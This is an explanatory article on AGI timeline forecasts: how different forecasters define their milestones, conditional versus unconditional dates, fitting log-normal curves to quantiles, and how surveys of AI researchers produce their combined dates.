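# AGI timelines: probabilities over years, and whether their revisions are systematic

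## What an AGI timeline forecast dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so forecasters give probabilities. An AGI timeline is one forecaster's probability distribution over the arrival date, with a probability for each year and some for the distant future and for never. Adding the probabilities up to a given date gives the cumulative probability, the chance that AGI will have arrived by then. Heads of AI companies, academic researchers, experienced forecasters and interested members of the public all make these forecasts, and other people use them to judge how urgent it is to work on AI safety or regulation.

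A recent timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group had just moved its dates sharply earlier, mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had reported on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic.

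The AI Futures Project uses these unfamiliar names because people define AGI so differently. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the group has more or less given up the term for precise work and dates narrower milestones instead. Other forecasters date different milestones, some far harder to reach than others.

### The milestones

The easiest one in common use is "weakly general AI", from the forecasting website Metaculus, where volunteers post probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an older wording of the question, has four tests for a single unified system:

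- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell machine from human in conversation.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams.
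- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, from less than 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person was supposed to find all of this easy. A milestone can stall for reasons that have little to do with ability, as the SAT test shows. Companies train their models on much of the public web, which very probably contains more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish enough about their data to prove otherwise.

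Metaculus also has a harder question, on the "first general AI system". Its conditions, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, include passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to unmask the machine, averaging 90% accuracy on questions from many fields of expertise, and assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this definition is both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the model car requirement could delay the date until well after AI does most remote work. But none of the conditions requires long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

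Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies. He had earlier described a test for the lower level to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Testers would check that a machine reaches human performance on a broad range of cognitive tasks, then let people try hard to find a task where it falls short. If they failed, he would consider the machine an AGI for practical purposes. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a similar approach but gives a numerical score. It adapts the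 test batteries that psychologists use on people and scores an AI from 0% to 100%, where 100% means the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

The AI Futures Project's first two milestones concern AI research itself. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says an Automated Coder (AC) exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human research team in the world working without AI. An AC speeds up building experiments, but a SAR also needs research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue.

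Human engineers already work with AI, so the standard "as productive as the human staff" would change as their AI tools did. AI Futures Project therefore defines each milestone with a thought experiment set in the present day. An AC placed in today's leading company, with 5% of the company's computing power, must make coding go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. A SAR must also meet that standard and, with 1% of the computing power, match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the company's top researcher.

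Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. In the corresponding thought experiment, it has the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in the large surveys of AI researchers, is even harder to reach because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical work, and the definition does not exempt even 5% of tasks.

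The table puts these in rough order of difficulty, with a date that somebody has given for each.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Minimal AGI | Legg, in The Decoder | 50% by 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AC | Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | 50% by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
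| SAR | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| HLMI | AI researchers surveyed in 2023, in 80,000 Hours | 50% by 2047 |

The dates don't rise with the difficulty of the milestone. A SAR must also be an AC, so a consistent forecaster can't think a SAR is more likely than an AC by any given date. The AC figures are later only because they are seven months older, and Lifland and Kokotajlo changed their minds in between. The HLMI figure is even older. A forecaster could reasonably put either SAR or Metaculus's general system first, because a SAR might be unable to assemble a model car, and a system that can assemble the car and pass the exams might be useless at research.

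Dates on Metaculus come with a wide range. For the general system, the range ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For weakly general AI, it began on 23 September 2026, about a month before the forecast was made. The range can begin in the past because, under the older wording, the date that counts is the day somebody first publicly describes a system that later proves to qualify, and a forecaster can think that day may already have passed.

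### One person, two dates

The year Legg forecasts depends on which milestone on his scale counts as AGI. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. One journalist could report that Legg expects AGI in 2028 and another that he expects it in the early 2030s, and both could quote him accurately. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with his 50% estimate for 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

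Conversely, two people can name the same year without agreeing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). That is similar to Legg's date, but the definition Hassabis gave in January 2026, quoted in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), is much closer to Legg's full AGI. It requires all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to create a new theory of physics on the level of general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical intelligence. If Hassabis still means this, he is several years more optimistic than Legg. If he has relaxed the definition without saying so, the two may agree. His remark that he is "updating nearer and nearer" suggests that he has changed his date and not his definition, though he didn't restate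 the definition when he gave the new date.

Large groups are no more consistent. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. As 80,000 Hours points out, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, which makes the 69-year gap hard to defend. Respondents may have pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep for themselves whatever machines could do, or they may not have thought about the question carefully.

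### When AI can, and when it does

Nearly all of these milestones are capabilities, which count as reached even if nobody uses them. An AC is defined by what a company *would rather* do, so the milestone can be met without any engineer losing a job. Some forecasters date effects instead. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used the computing power needed to train something like a human brain to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive. She defined this as AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

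The two kinds of date could be far apart. In 2024, Legg stood by even odds of AGI by 2028 but called its practical deployment "decades away", ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports. He said companies would not adopt it broadly unless costs fell and robotics matured. Malcolm Murray, an expert in AI risk management, similarly says in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) that the enormous inertia of the real world will delay full social change.

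Software has so far moved faster than this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. That is only weak evidence about the rest of the economy, because a hospital or a factory can't reorganise as quickly as a programmer can adopt a coding tool.

A careful forecaster gives a separate probability for the delay between AGI and its widespread use at work. A post discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and put a 25% chance on it by 2027. On one commenter's reading, the post also gave a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of AGI. Multiplying these gives a 12.5% chance of both. The commenter wanted the post's author to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028, but the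 forecast doesn't imply a collapse that early, because most of the change could come late in the ten-year window.

Metaculus separates AGI's arrival from its effects by asking what the world will be like five years after AGI, whenever it comes. In October 2026 its forecasters expected the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year then, and the American employment-to-population ratio to be 39.7%, with a range from 17.7% to 55.6%. Only 35 people had answered the first question and 28 the second, compared with about 1,900 who had forecast AGI's arrival date.

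Capability milestones also differ in what they require: a system can reach some by demonstration, such as Metaculus's, while others, such as AC and SAR, depend on replacing a working staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam argues from data on AI use at OpenAI and Google that systems manage much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmarks suggest. If he is right, the first kind of milestone will come well before the second.

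### If nobody slows down

An unconditional forecast gives the chance that something will happen, all things considered, while a conditional forecast gives the chance that it will happen if something else holds. The Metaculus dates are unconditional, so forecasters there have to allow for everything that might intervene. Users of the site have listed strong American regulation and a war over Taiwan among the factors that matter. The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

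For a long time the group was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Only in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) did it settle on forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, because it considered these more informative than guessing at the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. The choice matters in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training during 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, adds that timelines will lengthen if companies or governments act together to limit the pace.

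Some invented numbers show how to get from one kind of forecast to the other. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if there is no slowdown and a 30% chance if there is one, and thinks a slowdown 25% likely. The unconditional probability weights each figure by the chance of its condition:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 45% + 7.5% = 52.5%

If the chance of a slowdown now rises to 50%, the unconditional figure falls to 45%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the technology and neither conditional figure has changed. Anyone who saw only the unconditional figure would mistake the drop for growing scepticism about AI.

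The condition also needs careful wording, because governments and companies are more likely to slow AI development when it is advancing alarmingly fast. Futures without a slowdown therefore include a disproportionate share in which progress was too modest to alarm anyone, and AGI by 2028 is less likely in those. So AGI by 2028 can be less likely "if it turns out that nobody slowed down" than "if development ran at full technical speed". The AI Futures Project chose the second condition.

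Conditional forecasts are also harder to score afterwards. If a serious slowdown comes and 2027 ends without a SAR, Lifland and colleagues will have been neither right nor wrong, because their forecast was conditional on no such slowdown.

Even when two forecasts share a milestone and a condition, their probabilities can be spread differently over the years. For example, two forecasters can both give AGI a 50% chance by 2030 when one expects it within a year or two of that date and the other thinks it could come next year or next century. Forecasters also keep revising these distributions, mostly towards earlier dates, and an important question is whether they could have predicted the revisions.

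## How probability is spread over years

A forecaster might say at the end of 2026 that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 75% chance by the end of 2042. Each date is a quantile, meaning a date at which the cumulative probability reaches a stated level. The 50% quantile is the median. The forecaster hasn't given a probability for 2027 or any other single year, and estimating those requires fitting a curve to all three answers.

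### Fitting a curve to three answers

Let T be the number of years from the end of 2026 until AGI arrives. If F(t) is the cumulative probability after t years, the forecaster has said that F(2) = 25%, F(6) = 50% and F(16) = 75%. The density f(t) is the slope of F, or how fast probability is building up at time t. The chance that AGI arrives between two times a and b is the area under the density between them:

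P(a < T ≤ b) = F(b) − F(a)

The three answers are lopsided, with the 25% date four years before the median and the 75% date ten years after it, which rules out an ordinary bell curve. The waiting times of two, six and sixteen years are much more evenly spaced as ratios, since six is 3 times two and sixteen is about 2.7 times six. A log-normal curve treats equal ratios alike because it is a bell curve over the logarithm of the waiting time. It has a long tail of late dates and puts no probability in the past. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of estimates from a forecasting group, supports thinking in ratios on the grounds that the actual wait is about as likely to be twice the forecast as half of it.

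The log-normal formula needs the median wait, m, and a measure of spread, σ (sigma):

F(t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, whose 25% and 75% points lie 0.6745 either side of its centre. The median wait is 6 years. The early answer gives σ = ln(6/2) / 0.6745 = 1.63, and the late answer gives σ = ln(16/6) / 0.6745 = 1.45, for an average of 1.54. With σ = 1.54, the fitted curve reaches 24% by the end of 2028 and 74% by the end of 2042, each one percentage point below the forecaster's figure.

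### Mode, median and mean

The mode is the peak of the density, the single likeliest moment of arrival. For a log-normal, the density is

f(t) = 1 / (tσ√(2π)) × exp( −(ln(t/m))² / (2σ²) )

At the peak the slope of ln f(t) is zero. Differentiating gives −1/t − ln(t/m)/(σ²t) = 0, so ln(t/m) = −σ². The mean is the average of all the possible waits, each weighted by its probability. Since T equals m × e^(σZ), where Z follows the standard bell curve, and the average of e^(σZ) is e^(σ²/2), the three statistics are:

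- Mode: m × e^(−σ²) = 6 × 0.093 = 0.56 years, or July 2027
- Median: m = 6 years, or the end of 2032
- Mean: m × e^(σ²/2) = 6 × 3.27 = 19.6 years, or August 2046

This forecaster could be said to expect AGI in 2027 (the mode), 2032 (the median) or 2046 (the mean). The forecaster gives AGI only a 6% chance of arriving by the modal date and a 78% chance by the mean. The mean is the least reliable of the three because it depends on how far the last quarter of the probability extends beyond 2042, which the forecaster didn't specify.

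### Single years and the hazard rate

The probability that AGI arrives in a given year is the cumulative probability through that year minus the cumulative probability through the year before. For 2030, that is F(4) − F(3) = 39.6% − 32.6% = 7.0%.

The hazard rate answers a different question: if AGI still hasn't arrived when the year begins, how likely is it to arrive during that year? It divides the year's probability by whatever probability remains at the start:

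hazard = (F(t+1) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

For 2030 the hazard is 7.0% / 67.4% = 10.4%.

| Year | Chance of arrival in the year | Cumulative, by year's end | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 2028 | 11.5% | 23.8% | 13.2% |
| 2029 | 8.9% | 32.6% | 11.6% |
| 2030 | 7.0% | 39.6% | 10.4% |
| 2031 | 5.7% | 45.3% | 9.4% |

2027 is the likeliest year, yet the forecaster thinks AGI has nearly an 88% chance of not arriving in it. After 2028 the hazard falls, because every year without AGI is evidence that AGI is one of the harder problems on which the forecaster was hedging. (The same evidence shifts the median of whoever is still waiting.)

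A forecaster with a constant hazard of 10.9% a year would have the same six-year median but would reach 84% by the end of 2042, compared with 75% in the example. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development might want a hazard that rises for several years, which a log-normal with this much spread can't produce. The log-normal also starts from zero on the day of the forecast, so it gives January 2027 only a 0.3% chance and July 2027 about 1.2%. The forecaster never specified that difference. It comes from the formula, and year-by-year figures from any fitted curve contain details of this kind.

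### Room for "never"

AGI might never arrive, for example because of a catastrophe or a permanent ban. If q is the probability of "never" and G(t) is the cumulative curve for the cases where AGI does arrive, then

F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

and F levels off at 1 − q instead of 100%. Suppose the forecaster keeps the log-normal for G but adds a 10% chance of never. The median is now the date where G reaches 50/90, or 55.6%, which is in mid-2034, a year and a half later than before. The mode doesn't move, because every part of the density shrinks by the same tenth. If "never" has a probability above 50%, there is no median at all.

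The mean is the least suitable summary of a timeline. *What do you mean by a two-year AGI timeline* points out that any chance of "never", however small, makes the expected arrival time infinite or undefined, so a forecaster can only give a mean that is conditional on AGI arriving. According to the post, most people who name a number of years probably mean the median. It suggests also stating the chance of "never" when it isn't negligible.

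Vague late answers do little harm to a median, because it depends only on their being late, not on how late they are. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* offered respondents 21 answers, with years spaced one apart at first and a century apart by the end, followed by "later" and "never". The median answer for AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts was 2035. About 15% of respondents expected it by 2030, but that is a share of people, not a probability. If everyone who chose 2035 also thought 2029 quite possible, the poll would not show it.

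### What people say instead of a curve

Few forecasters publish a formula. The table shows how the example forecaster might put the same beliefs in the forms people actually use.

| Form | What the forecaster would say | What a listener still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| One date | "2032" | Which statistic it is, and how wide the spread is |
| A range | "2028 to 2042" | That half the probability lies outside it |
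| X% by year Y | "24% by the end of 2028" | Anything about later years |
| Two quantiles | "25% by 2028, 50% by 2032" | How long the late tail is |
| Three quantiles | The same, and "75% by 2042" | Single years, and the chance of "never" |
| Table by year | "12% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 9% in 2029 ..." | Which figures are beliefs and which came from the curve |
| Drawn curve | A plot of f or F | Exact values, unless the numbers come with it |

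People arguing about a single date can easily misunderstand each other. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* puts the chance of that at around 6%. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says a more precise one, with intermediate predictions to check along the way, would have been better. The 6% figure is much clearer because it has a date and a probability, but it doesn't show how probability is spread over other years. Early 2027 could even be the most likely time for AGI to arrive, since the example forecaster also gives AGI a 6% chance of arriving by the mode.

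Ranges are hard to interpret unless the speaker attaches a probability. Hassabis has given several within a year. Marcus contrasts Hassabis's "2030 plus or minus a year" with his statement a few months earlier that AGI was five to ten years away, which would be 2031 to 2036. Tom's Guide reports that by October 2026 Hassabis was saying two to three years, down from three to five. He changed his mind drastically if these ranges were meant to cover nearly all the possibilities, but much less if they were meant to cover half of them. The example forecaster's 50% range is roughly 2028 to 2042, while the 80% range is late 2027 to 2070.

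Two quantiles determine a log-normal distribution. A reader commenting on the April 2026 update from the AI Futures Project gave full automation of AI research and development a 25% chance by about mid-2028 and a 50% chance by early 2031. A log-normal with these quantiles gives a 75% chance by about 2037. The same reader later looked at the numbers more closely, decided they weren't that accurate, and said such views "aren't that stable on reflection". Extrapolating a tail from such numbers is risky, so it's better to ask forecasters for a third quantile.

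Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, with reasons for each part of the curve. The early part reflects the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. The later dates allow for a shortage of computing power, or for some weakness in today's systems that is hidden by their other limitations. The probability after 2045 is mostly an allowance for being fundamentally wrong about everything.

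### *AI 2027* and its date

The scenario *AI 2027* shows how misleading a modal year can be. Published in April 2025, it describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and setting off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 when the project started but 2028 by the time the scenario came out, as Astral Codex Ten's post *Introducing AI 2027* reported at the time. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and the post suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

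There's a reasonable case for writing a scenario around the mode, because a story has to say what happens and when, and can't easily include delays that nobody can name in advance. A probability distribution allows for these delays, which is partly why its median comes later than the mode. But a scenario with a year in its title sounds like a prediction for that year.

In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, and the press compared its output with the scenario's date. HotNews.ro, citing The Guardian, reported that AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, not in 2027. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) put the delay at about four years, with AI that codes almost autonomously now expected in May 2031. He added that the dates were representative values from a probability model and were not fixed.

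The AI Futures Project responded on 27 January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Its main complaint was that the articles had compared an old mode with a new date that wasn't a mode. The new date came from running the model once with every input set to its median, which can give a quite different answer from the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs. Several articles also treated that date as Kokotajlo's view, though the website was using the inputs of his colleague Eli Lifland. A model's output also differs from an all-things-considered forecast, in which the forecaster adjusts for what the model leaves out.

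Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as the group assumes, these are delays of about two and a half and three and a half years. The press was therefore right that the dates had moved later, but its figure of four years is a little high for Lifland and much too high for Kokotajlo. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

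The title of the November 2026 update, which puts the intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all", could cause the same confusion again. Lifland and colleagues call a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 *likely*, by which they mean a probability above 50%. In April 2025, 2027 was only Kokotajlo's most likely year, and he thought the explosion would more likely than not come later. The group's new forecast is therefore stronger than its old one. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worries that some people now go further and treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, when he considers it one possibility.

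### Legg's 2028

Shane Legg has been associated with 2028 for about 17 years, but second-hand reports differ on whether that year is the mean or the median of his forecast for AGI. According to Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline*, he published a probability curve in 2009 with its mode near 2025 and its mean near 2028. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI* reports that he announced a 50–50 chance of AGI by 2028 at the end of 2011, which would make 2028 the median.

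In a log-normal fitted to the 2009 figures, the mode is about 15 years after the end of 2009 and the mean about 18. The mean of a log-normal divided by its mode is e^(1.5σ²), so e^(1.5σ²) = 18/15 and σ is about 0.35. The median then falls in about 2027, only a year before the mean. The curve is so narrow that it hardly matters which statistic a reporter picks. The choice matters more in the running example, where the mode and the mean are 19 years apart.

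But that narrow curve would also have put about half its probability on AGI arriving by the end of 2026. Someone who kept the curve and only ruled out the years that passed without AGI would now have a median of around 2031. The Decoder reports that Legg more recently gave a 50% chance by 2028, which is earlier. So although the year has stayed the same, he must either have become more optimistic or have switched to an easier milestone. Either is possible, because the recent forecast is for minimal AGI, and the 2009 milestone may have been more demanding.

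### Should the curve be broad?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and hold a broad one. Informed people from different fields still disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow distribution has to assume that most of them see the matter less clearly. Experts who are famous for a particular date also often have very broad distributions themselves. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's curve for Top-Expert-Dominating AI peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone who heard only that the median was four years away would probably picture a range of three to five years.

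Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He concludes that a book that needs five years to have any influence has about a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A book that was much better than the author's other options before this discount is probably still better after it.

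Calling a forecast "broad" doesn't show how much probability it puts on the next few years. For example, a forecaster whose 80% interval is more than 40 years wide can still give AGI a 45% chance of arriving within five years. Averaging the views of experts who disagree can have a similar effect. If one expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and another gives it 4%, their equally weighted average is 42%. It would be accurate to tell a minister that the experts are deeply divided, but the minister might well conclude that there was no hurry.

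Ord recognizes this danger and compares a government that picks whichever plausible date it likes best to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. People can also accept his broad distribution and still think that most work should go into preparing for early arrival, because the world is less ready for it and plans are easier to fit to circumstances that have barely changed. How much the breadth of the distribution should affect a plan therefore depends on the probability that AGI arrives before the plan produces results, so a useful forecast should include that probability separately.

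### Does self-doubt make AGI later?

In a 2021 dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about timelines based on biology, a character called Humbali thinks it is modest for someone who expects AGI soon to move the date a bit later, since experts are often wrong. Humbali's argument uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. People who expect AGI before 2050 put more probability on each of the coming years than people who expect it later, so their distributions have lower entropy. Humbali says that if they admit they might be wrong, they should move towards maximum entropy, which would make their median later. Yudkowsky asks his readers whether this follows from general self-doubt alone.

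A forecaster can become less certain about when AGI will arrive without changing the median date. The entropy of a log-normal distribution is ln m + ln σ plus a constant, where m is the median time until AGI and σ measures the spread, so increasing σ alone raises the entropy. A larger σ also makes both very early and very late dates more likely. If the example forecaster's σ rises from 1.54 to 2, the median stays at the end of 2032, but the chance of AGI in 2027 rises from 12% to nearly 19%, and the chance by the end of 2028 rises from 24% to 29%.

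There is also no neutral state of complete ignorance to move towards. Spreading probability evenly over the next 100 years puts the median 50 years away, while spreading it over the next 1,000 years puts the median 500 years away. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the wait, between one month and 100 years, puts the median less than three years away. Each of these distributions has the maximum entropy for its scale and range, so Humbali would have to justify choosing one over the others.

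Doubt about a forecasting approach can move the median once the forecaster specifies an alternative. Suppose the example forecaster sees a 20% chance that the approach is wrong. If the alternative is an equally wide curve with a median 36 years away, the combined median moves from the end of 2032 to spring 2035. If the alternative is equally wide but its median is one year away, the combined median moves to spring 2031. Someone with a very early date will usually find that the credible alternatives are later, which is a good reason to move later. That reason comes from what other informed people think or how similar forecasts have turned out, rather than from the doubt itself, and the same reasoning would pull someone who expects AGI in 2150 towards earlier dates.

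A forecaster's considered distribution should already include the chance of being wrong, so adding that chance again would count it twice. A model's output usually doesn't include the chance that the model is mistaken, so adjusting it makes sense. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland has made such adjustments in both directions. In April 2025, two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he chose 2030, partly because the model might be flawed or missing something. In January 2026, he put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the new model did, but Top-Expert-Dominating AI a year and a half earlier. He thought progress after the Automated Coder was too slow in the model because it left out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy.

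## How a forecaster's curve is produced

The example forecaster's curve came from three answers and a formula. The largest surveys of AI researchers use a similar method with answers from more than a thousand people, then combine the resulting curves. Forecasting websites combine curves that people draw themselves. The AI Futures Project simulates the development of AI many times and counts how many simulations have reached a milestone by each date. These methods can shift a published date by years, even decades, without anybody changing their mind about AI.

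### Asking researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The details here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2061 in the first survey.

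AI Impacts gets from questionnaires to a date like 2042 in three steps:

1. Each respondent gives three points on a curve. Some give probabilities for fixed years, such as the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others give years for fixed probabilities, such as the dates by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.
2. An analyst fits a continuous curve to each person's three points.
3. The analyst averages everybody's cumulative probabilities at each date. The combined 50% date is where this average curve crosses 50%.

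*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that people who give probabilities for fixed years end up with later dates than people who give years for fixed probabilities, even though both forms of the question ask for points on the same curve. The finding comes from the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 round. The AI Futures Project calls the effect "huge" and takes it as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about when AGI will arrive. Someone without a settled view may feel safe giving a low probability for any year on the form, but may also find it natural to name a fairly near year for a 10% chance. A date that combines answers to both forms therefore depends partly on how many people got each one.

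The same thing may have happened in a 2026 survey about time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes one and a quarter doublings, so each would take about three years. The experts may have expected an abrupt slowdown, but perhaps they answered differently because one question fixed the date and the other fixed the task length.

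### What the fitted curve adds

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging both require judgement. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50. The respondent hasn't named a median, so the analyst has to get it from a fitted curve.

A log-normal curve through the respondent's first and last answers matches the middle one almost exactly. A Weibull curve through the same two answers, a type engineers use to model how long parts last before they fail, matches it to within about one percentage point. The log-normal puts the median 74 years away and the 90% date about 550 years away, while the Weibull puts them 68 and about 230 years away. The respondent's answers give no good reason to prefer either curve.

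The choice of curve matters most for milestones that respondents think are distant, such as the full automation of labour. In the latest round, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a gap in the first round too, with forecasts of 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation.

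*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants were asked about HLMI and others about full automation, so this gap could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. The two groups were large and drawn from the same pool of researchers, so they should have had similar beliefs, and the difference probably comes from the questions. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so big, though they think the definitions and wording may contribute.

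AI Impacts defines HLMI as AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, which leaves very little to automate in the 56 years between HLMI and the automation of every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes this gap look more reasonable than it is by describing HLMI as AI that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It is much easier to meet, and several decades could well pass between meeting it and automating every job.

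The choice of respondents also affects the date, with biases in both directions. The review warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. People at those companies tend to expect AGI sooner. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so it isn't safe to correct the 2042 date in either direction.

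### Asking whether before asking when

A respondent who thinks AGI may never arrive, or not for centuries, has trouble with a question that asks only for dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute split the question in two for its standing panel of AI experts. It asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and then when this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answers were 80% and 2050.

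So 2050 isn't the date by which the panel gives AGI an even chance. Multiplying the two answers gives

P(by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability must reach 50/80, or 62.5%, which happens later than 2050. That later date is the one to compare with AI Impacts' 2042, although the panel and AI Impacts forecast different milestones.

Even the 40% is only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the products. For example, suppose three panelists give 60%, 80% and 95% for AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, they give 50%, 30% and 90%, respectively, for its arrival by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances for AGI by 2050 are 30%, 24% and 86%, with a median of 30%. To avoid this error, an analyst has to multiply each panelist's two answers before taking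 the median.

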